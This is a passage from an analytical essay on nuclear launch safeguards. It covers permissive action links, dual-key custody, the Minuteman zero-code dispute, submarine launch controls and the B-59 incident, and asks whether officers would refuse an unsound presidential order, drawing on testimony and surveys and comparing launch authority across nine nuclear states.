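A permissive action link is a switch inside the weapon that interrupts the arming circuit until it receives the right code. According to Stevens, it was developed because the sensors Iklé had wanted used more widely did not suit every weapon. A missile warhead can sense the acceleration of a launch, but a demolition charge that soldiers carry into place has no distinctive motion to sense. Don Wilkes, a Sandia engineer, had invented a switch that could respond to a series of electrical pulses instead. If the code arrives only with a launch order, the people holding the weapon cannot use it on their own, even if they all agree.

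Minuteman missiles have a similar control, a code that unlocks the missile before the crew turns its keys. In an Air Force Global Strike Command article, Major Christopher Picinni, who managed codes at a missile base, compared unlocking the missile to cocking a single-action pistol and the crews' votes to pulling the trigger.

Safety sensors and coded locks both hold a circuit open, but a sensor should close it only once the missile is irrevocably on its way, while a lock should close it as soon as a proper order arrives, so that the force is ready in time. Sandia has kept the two kinds of device separate for this reason, so an unlocked weapon still has its protection against accidents.

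In a dual-key arrangement, the two key-holders answer to different governments. The United States supplied Britain with 60 Thor missiles, which were operational there from 1959 to 1963. A Royal Air Force officer held the key that started the launch, and an American officer held the key that armed the warhead, so neither government could use a Thor alone.

### Custody in Europe around 1960

American law required the United States to keep custody of its nuclear weapons in Europe in peacetime, even when they were mounted on allied aircraft. In November and December 1960, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961) inspected more than 15 nuclear sites in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. Chet Holifield, who led the group, wrote to John F. Kennedy in February 1961 about the danger of accidents and unauthorised use under the "fictional" custody system.

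A few days later Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, and Marvin Stern, a Pentagon official who had spent six months studying weapon safety, briefed the former secretary of state Dean Acheson. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern* records what they told him. At one allied base, two F-84F fighters stood ready to take off within five minutes with American weapons on board. One American officer sat by a telephone in the pilots' ready room. Four guards stood outside the fence, and one American serviceman stood inside it with both weapons. Wiesner thought it was clear that the allied unit could have taken off with them if it had wanted to.

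Stern mentioned that a congressman had found the American "key" hanging on the wall of a control room. An ally who could reach both keys could launch without American consent, so the dual key at that site was a formality. Wiesner thought the Thor sites in Britain and the units with short-range Honest John rockets in Turkey were following legal procedures. The weakness was therefore in how some sites applied the rule.

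In an appraisal published by the National Security Archive, a State Department official wrote that many of the inspectors had found what they hoped to find. But a visitor to allied bases in April 1962 reported something similar in notes the Archive has also published. Americans at the Air Force sites did not control access to the fenced areas where the armed aircraft and missiles stood. They kept account of the weapons and relied on allied guards to deal with intruders. Allied personnel worked so closely with the weapons that they were helping to enforce the two-person rule on the Americans, the reverse of what the law intended.

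The committee also worried about the "always" half of the always/never dilemma. According to the State Department's appraisal, the committee wanted a second communications network for American forces in case NATO governments wavered in an emergency, and feared that allies might stop the United States from using weapons it wanted to use, which a dual key allows them to do.

During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy did not rely on the dual-key arrangements for the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told the American custodians to destroy or disable the missiles if anyone tried to fire them without the president's authority.

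### Military resistance to coded locks

Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, had travelled with the inspectors as their scientific adviser. Sandia engineers had shown him Wilkes's switch earlier that year as a safety device for demolition charges. When he returned, he saw that the switch could also address the committee's worries about custody.

Stern explained to Acheson the armed services' serious objection to locks, which was that an enemy could disarm the force by killing the people who held the codes. A handful of weapons on Washington, Omaha and Norfolk could kill everyone entitled to give the order to attack. This did not alarm the military while the weapons had no locks, because it expected aircraft commanders, as loyal Americans, to realise that a war had started and to attack. A commander cut off from headquarters could not use locked weapons. Stern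 disliked the existing plan because scattered commanders acting alone would miss many of their targets, and one of them might mistake an accident for an attack.

Three Pentagon committees studied the question in 1961, and according to Stevens, some of their studies favoured having no device, on the view that guards were enough. The Joint Chiefs argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness. The services also objected to the lock's original name, Prescribed Action Link, and insisted on "Permissive" instead of "Prescribed". Sandia's engineers had already met this kind of resistance over the safety sensors, which some people called "goof-proofers". Stevens heard that an officer had bluntly told a Sandia manager that there were no goofs among Air Force personnel.

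On 6 June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for all the nuclear weapons in NATO commands, in American as well as allied units. The order, reproduced in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), required about $23 million in extra funding from Congress. In a hearing published by the National Security Archive, Holifield told General Lyman Lemnitzer that members of the committee that had raised the alarm supported the locks, but feared a decision to fit them to every weapon before anyone had experience of using them.

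That caution had some basis. The locks' batteries and chargers began to cause problems, and Sandia sent engineers to Europe to work with the troops on fixing the equipment and procedures. Stevens found that some officers still resented the locks long afterwards because they thought civilians had forced them to accept a device that made wartime missions less likely to succeed. He does not report any mission or exercise that failed because of a lock, and the locks have never been used in a nuclear war, so it is unknown how much they would reduce the chance of success.

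Some weapons could not be fitted with a lock. The Davy Crockett was a jeep-mounted gun with a three-man crew that fired a nuclear shell up to 2.4 miles. According to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, it was too small for a lock, and American officials worried that soldiers would fire it without authority in a crisis. It stayed in West Germany until 1967. A small crew near the front line, probably under attack and out of contact, would have had the strongest temptation to fire, with the least protection on its weapon to prevent it.

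The same conflict arose again with later weapons. When the Air Force put a new bomb on ageing F-4 fighters that stood on alert for NATO, the aircraft could not operate one of the bomb's two safety features in flight. Stevens wanted the ground crew to operate it as late as possible before take-off. The Air Force chose to keep the aircraft on alert without that feature.

### The dispute over eight zeros

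Kennedy's order did not cover the Minuteman missiles in the United States, the first of which went on alert during the Cuban crisis. In August 1963 the Pentagon was still waiting for a feasibility study before deciding whether to put locks on them, according to the summary of the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963).

Launch centres later had a panel with eight thumbwheels for entering an unlock code. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, wrote that SAC had quietly set the code to 00000000, and that his checklist told him to make sure nobody had dialled in anything else. *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence* quotes his view that SAC was less concerned about unauthorised launches than about safeguards that might interfere with a wartime order. After newspapers picked up the story in 2013, the House Armed Services Committee asked whether the code had been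 eight zeros from 1962 to 1977. The Air Force denied that crews had ever used an all-zero code to unlock a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) replied with documents. According to the manual in force in June 1973, the code switches would stand at 00000000 "under normal conditions". The launch checklist had a step for turning the unlocking switch but none for entering a code. The checklist in the March 1978 manual did include that step. According to SAC's own history for 1977, the command made the change because it needed to end the launch centres' independent ability to launch. It removed the code from the centres and arranged for it to arrive with the launch order.

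The SAC history is the strongest evidence, because an official historian wrote it decades before the dispute and it does not depend on Blair's memory. It shows that the code was in the launch centre until 1977. The claim that crews would have fired with the switches at zero rests on the manual, the missing step and Blair's testimony, which he said thousands of other former crew members could confirm. The phrase "normal conditions" leaves a little room for a different setting in war, which the Air Force might have had in mind. The digits hardly matter for safety, because a code cannot stop a crew that already has it. The starting date of 1962 is the weakest part of the story, since the Pentagon had not yet decided on a lock in August 1963.

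SAC introduced the outside code partly to save money. It wanted fewer crews, each working more frequent shifts, so it planned to let one officer sleep on duty. Blair says officers had been doing so for years, against the two-person rule, and that the Air Force had knowingly tolerated it. A sleeping officer could not notice a wrong act by the other, so for part of each shift one person was in effect on duty alone. He still could not have launched, because he could not turn both keys and needed a second crew's vote. After 1977 the Air Force no longer depended on both officers staying awake.

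### Submarines and British weapons

Until 1997, the crews of American missile submarines could launch without a code from outside the submarine. Codes came late because a submarine may be out of contact when it matters most, and because the Navy had long argued that nobody could steal a missile from one at sea. The Pentagon's 1994 Nuclear Posture Review set the deadline for coded controls on all American weapons. According to published accounts, the launch message now gives the crew the combination to a safe holding a key they need to fire. Before that, the main protection against an unauthorised launch was the number of people whose help a captain would have needed.

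Britain went further in trusting its officers. In the 1960s the government's chief scientific adviser, Solly Zuckerman, pressed for coded locks on the Polaris submarines. The Royal Navy objected that they would imply senior officers might disobey clear orders, according to files the BBC reported on in 2007. The Royal Air Force's own nuclear bombs, withdrawn in 1998, had a simple key and no code. British Trident submarines still carry no lock that needs a code from London. The case for doing without one is stronger in Britain than in the United States, because Britain usually has a single missile submarine on patrol, and an attack on London could kill the people who would send the code.

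No British or American submarine has fired a nuclear missile without authority. American boats patrolled for about 37 years without needing codes from outside the boat to launch, and British ones have done so for about 58. By the 3/n rule used earlier, those 95 years combined are compatible with a yearly risk of up to about 3% for each force. The actual risk is almost certainly far lower, because an unauthorised launch needs several officers to agree. But the record alone does not prove that the Navy was right about locks.

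### The submarine B-59

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges, which make a loud bang, to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The submarine carried one nuclear torpedo. John Peterson, a lieutenant on the destroyer *Beale*, said in 2002 that his crew resented being limited to practice charges and had added hand grenades, according to the National Security Archive.

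In the popular version, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, wanted to fire the torpedo, and a third officer, Vasily Arkhipov, refused to consent. Arkhipov was chief of staff of the submarine brigade and happened to be aboard. The witnesses' accounts differ from this version and from each other.

| Witness | Where he was | When the captain called for the torpedo | What ended it |
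|---|---|---|---|
| Arkhipov, in 1997 | On the conning tower with Savitsky | Mentioned no such order | "It became clear" that American aircraft were firing past the submarine |
| Vadim Orlov, head of radio intercept | Aboard, below | Before surfacing | Savitsky controlled his anger and consulted Arkhipov and Maslennikov |
| Anatoly Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov, officers | Aboard, below | Before surfacing | Savitsky changed his mind and surfaced |
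| Ryurik Ketov, captain of another submarine | Not aboard | After surfacing | Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, and called Savitsky back |

Orlov gave the most dramatic account, recorded in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002), in which Savitsky shouted that they would die but would sink all the American ships. According to Peace News, Orlov, Leonenko and Mikhailov agree that he ordered the torpedo prepared while the boat was submerged and then dropped the order. Ketov told the historian Svetlana Savranskaya in 2012 that the crisis came on the surface. By his account, American planes dazzled Savitsky with searchlights and fired their guns, and he believed the war had begun. He called for an urgent dive and for the torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down. The delay gave Arkhipov time to calm him, and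 the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

Arkhipov was the only man known to have been beside Savitsky who later spoke publicly about the incident. He saw the press reports as a plot to defame the Soviet navy, which gave him reason to say little. The National Security Archive notes that he gave no account of his own role. He did say that a blinded captain could have dived on instinct, mistaken the shooting for war and used his weapons. The report that the brigade's officers drafted in December 1962 contained nothing about the incident.

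It is reasonably well established that Savitsky called for the nuclear torpedo and that no one fired it. How close he came to firing is less clear, because the torpedo needed some preparation and he could have ordered it readied without ordering it fired. Accounts of the consent rule also differ. According to Peace News and material at the National Security Archive, two other officers had to confirm the order. The National Interest's *A Hidden Russian Submarine Almost Killed Millions during the Cuban Missile Crisis* reports that the captain and the political officer would normally have been enough, and that Arkhipov had a say only because he was on board. Neither Orlov nor Ketov describes a vote; Orlov describes a consultation, and Ketov describes one man calming another.

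If Ketov is right, Arkhipov helped because he had stayed on the tower long enough to understand the signals, so he had better information than the captain. Two officers below, hearing the same explosions in the same stifling boat, might easily have agreed that war had begun. This is the danger of dependent failure, and a rule requiring a second officer's consent would not have corrected their belief.

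### What gets past the safeguards

The table rates each safeguard against six ways of misusing a weapon, assuming that people follow the rules.

| Safeguard | Theft | A lone insider | One person's mistake | Collusion | A shared false belief | A valid but unsound order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person rule | Little help | Stops | Often stops | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Vote of a second crew | No help | Stops | Stops | Stops, unless the second crew joins in | Fails if both crews hold it | Fails |
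| Sealed authentication codes | No help | Stop a forged order | Stop a garbled order | Fail if a code-holder joins in | Fail | Fail |
| Coded lock, code held outside | Stops quick use | Stops | Stops, unless the code is already in | Stops, unless a code-holder joins in | Stops if only the crew holds it | Fails |
| Dual key | Little help | Stops | Often stops | Stops, unless people from both countries join in | Fails if both hold it | Stops, unless both governments order it |

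Keeping launch codes outside the crews moves the risk of collusion to the officers who store and send the codes, the part of the system Blair worried about most. These officers are senior, fewer in number and screened by the armed forces as the crews are, but can affect far more weapons than any one crew.

A coded lock can prevent a launch when people below headquarters share a false belief, but not when the people who release the codes share it. Stern gave Acheson the example of Lincoln Air Force Base in Nebraska, 40 miles from SAC's headquarters at Omaha. An aircraft commander at Lincoln who saw a mushroom cloud from an accident at Omaha might have concluded that the war had begun. A lock would have stopped that commander, because nobody in Omaha or Washington would have sent him the code. It would not have stopped a launch in June 1980 if the senior officers and the president had believed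 the faulty screens, because they would have released the codes themselves.

Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* notes that no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident or without authority, despite numerous accidents and close calls. This record is weak evidence for the locks, because it also covers the years before American weapons had any, and British weapons, some of which never had them. Better evidence for the safeguards comes from the particular weaknesses they removed. For example, two armed fighters in the care of one serviceman were a greater risk than the same fighters with locked bombs.

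The dual key is the only entry in the table that can stop a leader's valid but unsound order, and it covers only the weapons that two governments share. A British prime minister could have blocked the launch of a Thor missile, but had no say over an American missile in Montana. The United States still keeps nuclear bombs ready in several European countries for allied pilots to drop. An ally that thought a president's order was unsound could ground its own aircraft, but the president could then send an American crew.

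## Testimony and surveys on whether an unsound order would be refused

Apart from the few bombs that the United States shares with allies, the only safeguard against a valid but unsound order from the president is a person who refuses to carry it out. Defenders of sole authority often say that somebody would refuse. This claim is untested, because no president since Truman has ordered a nuclear strike. The available evidence is a few episodes in which officials worried about such an order, commanders' answers to senators, and soldiers' answers to pollsters.

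### Major Hering's question

In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major who had rescued downed pilots in Vietnam, was training at Vandenberg Air Force Base to become a missile launch officer. He asked how he could know that a launch order was proper, and kept asking when the answers did not satisfy him. The Air Force took him off missile duty and later discharged him.

Accounts of what Hering asked differ. According to Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?*, he approached his teacher after class and asked how he could know that the order "came from a sane president". Slate's *An unsung hero of the nuclear age* (2011) reports that he asked whether the order was "lawful", and that his lawyer later spoke of a president gone "berserk". In *The President and the Bomb, Part III* (2017), Wellerstein has Hering asking whether the order was legal, considered and sane.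 Wellerstein tracked him down more than forty years later and worked on the wording with radio producers, using a journal that Hering had kept in 1973. The journal and a magazine article printed with the record of congressional hearings in 1976 are the sources closest to the events.

The difference in wording matters because lawyers and senior officers can tell a launch officer that someone has checked whether a strike is lawful, but nobody has the job of checking whether the president is sane.

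Hering's case shows that the Air Force treated his question as a sign of unreliability, but not whether a crew would refuse an order, because he never refused one. His journal records that an officer told him of his disqualification in front of his family, and he wrote beside the stated reason that "a more false statement has yet to be made". The Air Force held that an officer in a launch bunker did not need to know whether the order was lawful. It had a practical reason, since a crew that judged each order for itself might also block a justified one. But if the armed forces remove people who raise such doubts in training, they cannot expect many of those who remain to raise them during a launch.

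### Schlesinger in 1974 and Milley in 2021

Senior officials have twice taken steps that suggest they did not trust the normal procedure to stop a bad order. In the summer of 1974, during the last weeks of his presidency, Richard Nixon was drinking heavily and facing impeachment. According to Axios' *The danger of "sole authority" on nuclear weapons*, his defence secretary, James Schlesinger, wanted officers to consult him before acting on any nuclear order from Nixon.

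No written copy of Schlesinger's instruction is public. The story comes from what he and other officials told reporters, starting within weeks of Nixon's resignation, when they had reason to present themselves as vigilant. It is plausible, but nobody knows how firmly Schlesinger made the request or whether the officers would have followed it during a crisis.

Schlesinger's right to make the request is also unclear. Under a Pentagon directive whose unclassified version dates from 1974, the chain of command ran from the president to the secretary of defense and then through the Joint Chiefs of Staff, which would have given him some claim to see an order first. But Bruce Blair told Wellerstein that insiders understood the secretary to be only an adviser, and that the directive was mainly meant to force the services to spend money on national command centres. In Air Force doctrine from 2015,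 the order goes from the president through the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to the commanders, without the secretary. William Perry, defence secretary under Bill Clinton, also said that the secretary was not in the chain. Yet Brian McKeon, a former acting under secretary of defense, told the Senate in 2017 that the chain ran from the president to the secretary and then to the head of STRATCOM.

The second episode followed the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Two days later Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, wrote to her colleagues that she had talked to General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, about how to prevent an unstable president from ordering a nuclear strike. That September, the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa reported that Milley had called in senior officers from the Pentagon war room to go over the launch procedures, and that he had told Pelosi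 "we're not going to allow anything crazy, illegal, immoral or unethical to happen".

Milley testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee the same month. He said that he had held the meeting to refresh everyone's memory of the procedure, that he was not qualified to judge the president's mental health, and that he had not tried to put himself into the chain of command. His testimony and the book both describe the meeting but differ on its purpose. The difference matters because a chairman's job includes reviewing the procedure but not adding a step to it.

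The assurance to Pelosi went further than the law does. An officer may refuse an illegal order, but the law has no category for a "crazy" one, and a president may lawfully give an order that the chairman thinks immoral.

Neither Nixon nor Trump gave a nuclear order, so these precautions were never tested. Both depended on one official's judgement and on other officers' willingness to follow an improvised arrangement that could at most have caused delay. They also put the "always" half of the always/never dilemma at risk, because a justified order might have arrived too late if officers had waited for Schlesinger to come to the telephone during a real attack.

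### What commanders told Congress

Concern about Nixon led the House of Representatives to examine the question. Clement Zablocki, who chaired its subcommittee on international security, requested the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to order the use of nuclear weapons* (1975), which used open sources to compare the arrangements in the United States, Britain, France, the Soviet Union and China. His subcommittee held hearings in 1976 on bills about first use. The record, *First use of nuclear weapons* (House Committee on International Relations, 1976), includes the article on Hering. Congress did not change the president's authority.

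The foreign affairs committees of the House and Senate did not hold another hearing on the subject for 41 years. Senator Bob Corker convened one in November 2017, after Trump had threatened North Korea with "fire and fury". At the hearing, transcribed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019), Democratic senator Chris Murphy said that he and others feared the president was so unstable that he might order a strike wildly out of step with American interests.

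The main witness was General Robert Kehler, who commanded STRATCOM from 2011 to 2013. In *Statement of General C. Robert Kehler* (Kehler, 2017), he wrote that members of the armed forces must follow legal orders from a proper authority and must question, and ultimately refuse, illegal ones. Three principles from the law of war apply to nuclear weapons as they do to any others. A strike must serve a military purpose (necessity), be directed at military targets (distinction), and not be expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain (proportionality).

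Senator Ben Cardin then asked whether Kehler could have disobeyed the president if a first strike failed the test of proportionality, and Kehler said yes. Senator Ron Johnson asked what he would do with an order that had not gone through the usual process. Kehler replied that he would have said he had a question and was "not ready to proceed". When Johnson asked what would happen next, Kehler answered, "I do not know exactly," and the room laughed.

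McKeon supposed that if a commander refused, the president would first tell the defence secretary to order the commander to comply. If the commander still resisted, the president would have to replace the secretary or the commander, and the country would have "a real constitutional crisis". On this account, a refusal would delay a launch, but the dispute would end only if the president gave up or ran out of officials who would object.

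Kehler also did not think that skipping the usual consultation made an order illegal. Corker described an unexpected call, with no discussion in the National Security Council, and Kehler replied that he had never felt he had to vet orders through the council. He would have had to judge the order's legality himself, with his lawyers.

The political scientist Peter Feaver, the third witness, thought that a president who woke the military in a rage would need the cooperation of many people, who would ask questions. But if the military woke the president with a warning of attack, Feaver believed the system would carry out whatever order the president gave. This is a large concession, because the false alarms of the Cold War were all warnings of attack.

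Kehler and McKeon said that the responsibility for refusing an order lay with a few senior people. Kehler had served in launch bunkers as a young officer, with no way of knowing whether his target was legal. McKeon said that the system was meant to spare a 23-year-old lieutenant that decision. Senator Ed Markey replied that the senior people were a poor check, since the president had chosen most of them. As a counterexample, McKeon described an unnamed four-star commander who had foreseen an order that might be illegal and had started asking Pentagon lawyers about it months in advance. The order did not concern nuclear weapons, but this was the only case that any witness gave of a commander preparing to question an order.

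Four days later General John Hyten, then head of STRATCOM, discussed the same question at a security conference in Halifax, Canada. *Head of US nuke operations would push back on illegal launch order* (Insinna, 2017) reports that Hyten said he would tell Trump if an order was illegal, Trump would ask what would be legal, and the two would work out options with "a mix of capabilities". Newspapers treated this as a promise to refuse. Hyten's statement counts for more than Kehler's testimony because Hyten held the post at the time and said that he had discussed the process with Trump. But he described a negotiation that ends with a legal strike, and he assumed that the president would accept his general's legal opinion.

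### Lawful and still unsound

The law gives officers a reason to obey an order that may be unlawful, because they are fairly safe from prosecution if they obey but not if they refuse. Military courts presume that an order is lawful, and anyone who disobeys takes the risk of being wrong. Wilful disobedience of a superior officer in wartime can carry the death penalty. The presumption does not cover a plainly criminal order. When Lieutenant William Calley said that he had been following orders in the 1968 massacre at My Lai in Vietnam, the court asked whether a person of ordinary sense would have known that the orders were unlawful, and his obedience did not excuse him.

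Senator Todd Young asked what standard an officer should use to decide whether a nuclear strike was proportionate. Kehler, a former commander of US Strategic Command, could not describe one offhand, and McKeon said he knew of none because such cases seldom reach a court.

Lawyers clear the prepared options in advance, so officers who receive an order for one of them have little left to examine. Young pointed out that considering a legal question beforehand does not necessarily settle it. Whether a strike is proportionate depends partly on what it would achieve at the time, so a plan approved for a war with Russia might be grossly excessive in a border clash.

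An order can therefore pass every legal test and still be a disaster. The table gives a rough view of four cases.

| Order | Likely legal position | Chance that an officer refuses on legal grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy a city that has no military value, in peacetime | Plainly unlawful | Good, if the order reaches someone who knows the target |
| Strike North Korea's missiles first, without a vote in Congress | Disputed | Uncertain |
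| Carry out a prepared strike after a warning that is in fact false | Lawful self-defence, as far as anyone can tell | Almost none |
| Carry out a prepared strike chosen by a drunk or panicking president in a real crisis | Probably lawful | Slight |

The witnesses disagreed about the president's legal authority to go to war with North Korea. McKeon thought that a preventive war would need a vote in Congress. Feaver, who is not a lawyer, noted that the Korean War had ended only in an armistice, so old United Nations resolutions might already supply some legal basis. A commander who wanted to refuse an order would therefore have found legal opinion divided.

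Officers also learn that it is not their job to judge whether using nuclear weapons is wise. According to the 2015 Air Force doctrine that Wellerstein quotes, using them "will always be a political decision and not a military one". He expects officers to find a way around an obviously deranged order, but doubts they would stop one that was merely rash or ill-advised. He calls relying on disobedience "just hoping things will break in a way that would be convenient".

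### The dispute over illegal orders

At the 2017 hearing Marco Rubio, then a senator, warned against "bunker lawyers" who would disobey any order they disliked. Eight years later a national dispute arose over the limits of the duty to refuse. *Refusing Illegal Military Orders* (Riebling, 2025) reports that Democratic lawmakers released a video on 18 November 2025 urging members of the armed forces to refuse illegal orders. The six lawmakers were all former members of the armed forces or intelligence agencies. The video was not about nuclear weapons, but it described the same duty that Kehler and Hyten had relied on.

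Trump called the video seditious. The Pentagon argued that the law presumes orders to be legal and that a service member's personal philosophy does not excuse disobedience. This is correct in law. There is also a serious argument that politicians who urge troops to refuse illegal orders without naming any may leave young soldiers guessing which ones they mean. Kehler had warned in 2017 that conflicting signals could cause "confusion, or paralysis" in the nuclear forces at a critical moment. The lawmakers argued that they had only restated what every recruit learns.

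Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to court-martial one of the six, Senator Mark Kelly, who is still subject to military law as a retired Navy captain. Hegseth later moved to demote him and cut his retirement pay. Kelly sued on 12 January 2026 (Raw Story, *Pete Hegseth sued by Mark Kelly after demotion threat*, 2026), claiming that the Pentagon was threatening his pension because he had criticised the administration (The First Amendment Encyclopedia, *Mark Kelly v. Pete Hegseth*, 2026). In February a federal judge blocked the punishment while the case continued, and a grand jury declined to indict the lawmakers. To mark the video's first anniversary, VoteVets (2026), a group that supports Democratic veterans, wrote that Trump had tried to prosecute them "but the law was on their side".

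The courts' response may reassure retired officers who want to speak about the duty to refuse. Serving officers have less protection, because courts give the armed forces much more latitude to restrict what they say. An officer who saw a senator threatened with demotion for stating the rule in general terms could reasonably expect worse for applying it to a particular order. Nobody has measured whether the dispute changed what officers would do.

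### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the war revived the question of what a president might do with nuclear weapons against a country that has none. In May, Paul Slovic and Rose McDermott, who had worked together on the survey about bombing an Iranian city, published *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* (Slovic and McDermott, 2026). They claimed that Trump exhibits many of the psychological characteristics that may trigger unwise and indefensible nuclear use, and called on Congress and on responsible military and civilian leaders to prevent such use. They based their judgement on Trump's public behaviour and did not examine him.

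Trump has repeatedly rejected using nuclear weapons against Iran. When a reporter in the Oval Office asked on 31 August whether he would rule it out, he replied, "The answer is yes" (The Yeshiva World, *NUCLEAR OPTION RULED OUT*). He said Iran was already defeated militarily and called the idea of also using a nuclear weapon "a stupid question" (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump dismisses possibility of using nuclear weapon against Iran*). He also played down the chance of conventional escalation after an exchange of strikes the previous weekend (Nicastro, 2026, *Iran War Day 186*). In October he said, "I wouldn't use nuclear. We don't have to" (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump Rules Out Nuclear Weapons, Ground Troops in Iran*).

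These statements, and more than seven months of war without nuclear use, count against the more alarming predictions. They are weaker evidence of what would happen in a war that was going badly, because Trump's stated reason was that he did not need the weapons. Under sole authority he could also change his mind without asking anyone.

It is unclear whether officers would have had legal grounds to refuse a presidential order to use nuclear weapons against Iran. The 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, which was policy and not law, ruled out nuclear use against countries that had no nuclear weapons and were complying with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Feaver told the Senate that it did not specify who decides whether a country is complying, and he inferred that the White House would. If so, a president could have satisfied the policy by declaring Iran in breach of the treaty.

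The Pentagon's Elbridge Colby has defended the administration's separate effort to give the president more nuclear options. He argues for limited strikes, between doing nothing and all-out war, because an enemy may not believe a threat that no president would carry out. Klippenstein reports that Colby wants options a president could "plausibly authorize", and objects that Congress and the press have hardly discussed them. A low-yield strike on an isolated military base passes the legal tests of distinction and proportionality far more easily than a large strike. The more such options lawyers have cleared, the fewer orders an officer could refuse as illegal, even though the first small strike might start a much larger war.

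### What soldiers say they would do

In 2025 the Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, directed by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, polled 818 active-duty American service members. UMass Amherst (2025) reported that 80% understood their duty to uphold the constitution, human rights and humanitarian law even when ordered to violate them. *The duty to disobey (an order to conduct an unlawful nuclear strike)* reported that only 9% said they would "obey any order". When service members were asked without prompting when they would disobey, the most common answer was harm to civilians, mentioned by 26%.

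Troops answered very differently when asked about a specific order. Air Force Times' *4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders* reports that 69% of troops asked before any discussion of unlawful orders said they would obey an order to drop a nuclear bomb on a civilian city. If those troops were typical of the whole sample, at least 49% of service members both understood the duty to disobey and would have dropped the bomb. Many of them may not have recognised the order as unlawful, perhaps because they associate nuclear weapons with Hiroshima and official war plans.

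When the researchers told troops that shooting civilians violated international law, the share willing to disobey such an order rose by eight percentage points. Troops who had first answered questions about "manifestly unlawful orders" were much more likely to say they would refuse particular ones. Such reminders are a promising and inexpensive tool for training, but their effect also shows how unstable the answers are. A launch crew works from a coded message and a checklist, neither of which mentions the law of war.

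If each Minuteman launch officer obeyed 69% of the time, the rate found in the survey, and did so independently of the others, both officers in a crew would turn their keys 48% of the time. At least two of a squadron's five crews, the number needed to launch, would do so about 78% of the time. The true figure would probably be higher, because the crews have passed a screening programme that favours people committed to the mission and would not know that the target was a city.

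In UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*, Carpenter herself calls it "a murkier question" whether troops would disobey. Experiments on obedience suggest that people overestimate their own resistance. Psychiatrists whom Milgram consulted expected about one subject in a thousand to give the strongest shock, but about two-thirds did. In a 2012 study in Amsterdam, Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul van Lange asked students to write to their friends recommending a plainly unethical experiment, and 77% complied. Of a separate group who only imagined the request, about 4% thought they would comply.

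Soldiers' answers may be more honest than the students' predictions, since 69% admitted that they would obey. The experiments suggest that the remaining 31% probably overstates how many would actually refuse. In some cases more could refuse, because killing a city is far more serious than writing a dishonest letter and because, as Milgram's experiments showed, seeing others refuse makes people more likely to do so. These reasons apply best to a slow, unprompted order that senior officers can discuss with one another, and hardly at all to two officers underground who have a valid code and a few minutes.

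### What the public thinks

A poll by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carnegie Corporation, reported by Knight-Boyle, found that 61% of Americans were somewhat or very uncomfortable with the president's sole authority to order nuclear use. A 2024 Pentagon report to Congress on nuclear strategy reaffirmed that authority, and bills that would require someone else's consent have not passed.

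Many respondents in Slovic and McDermott's survey chose to bomb an Iranian city, which suggests that people can be uncomfortable with one person deciding without opposing nuclear use. In 2025 the University of Massachusetts lab also asked the public, troops and veterans about the most important reasons never to use nuclear weapons. According to UMass Amherst, both the public and people with military training most often named environmental catastrophe and indiscriminate harm to civilians, though people with military training were more likely to mention the risk of nuclear retaliation. Carpenter read the answers as a growing desire for stronger norms and safeguards. Yet if the 69% figure is typical, many service members who can give good reasons never to use nuclear weapons would still drop one when ordered.

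## Comparison of launch authority in the nine nuclear-armed states

The US president needs nobody's consent to order a launch, which is why a refusal by American officers would matter so much. Some other nuclear-armed states, at least on paper, give the decision to a committee or have a second minister share it. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) compares the rules in all nine states, which few researchers had attempted since the 1970s. The table follows its findings and adds later changes.

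| State | Who may lawfully order use | Who takes part in passing the order on | If the leader is dead or unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The president alone | The Pentagon war room, then crews in pairs | The vice president, then a line of succession fixed by law |
| Russia | The president alone, under published doctrine | The defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, whose codes may be essential | The prime minister; the officers who run Perimeter if all contact is lost |
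| Britain | The prime minister alone | Two Cabinet Office officials, then two people at each stage | Up to three secret deputies, then sealed letters to submarine commanders |
| France | The president alone | The head of the president's military staff, the chief of the defence staff and a separate security chain | The president of the Senate, then the government; emergency arrangements are secret |
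| China | The Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi Jinping | The military's joint staff, with warheads possibly under a separate command | No known rule |
| Israel | No published rule; the prime minister, probably with the defence minister | Possibly the chief of staff | An acting prime minister |
| India | The prime minister, through a council of ministers | The national security adviser and the Strategic Forces Command | An alternate chain of command, with no published details |
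| Pakistan | The National Command Authority, chaired by the prime minister | The Strategic Plans Division, under the army chief since 2025 | The foreign minister, then other civilians, by accounts that predate 2025 |
| North Korea | Kim Jong Un alone | A command organisation whose members he appoints | A strike under a plan made in advance; he may also delegate |

The evidence for some entries is much stronger than for others. The American and French rules of succession are in published law, but the Israeli entry relies on journalists and a few scholars because Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons.

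### Single leaders in Washington, Paris and Pyongyang

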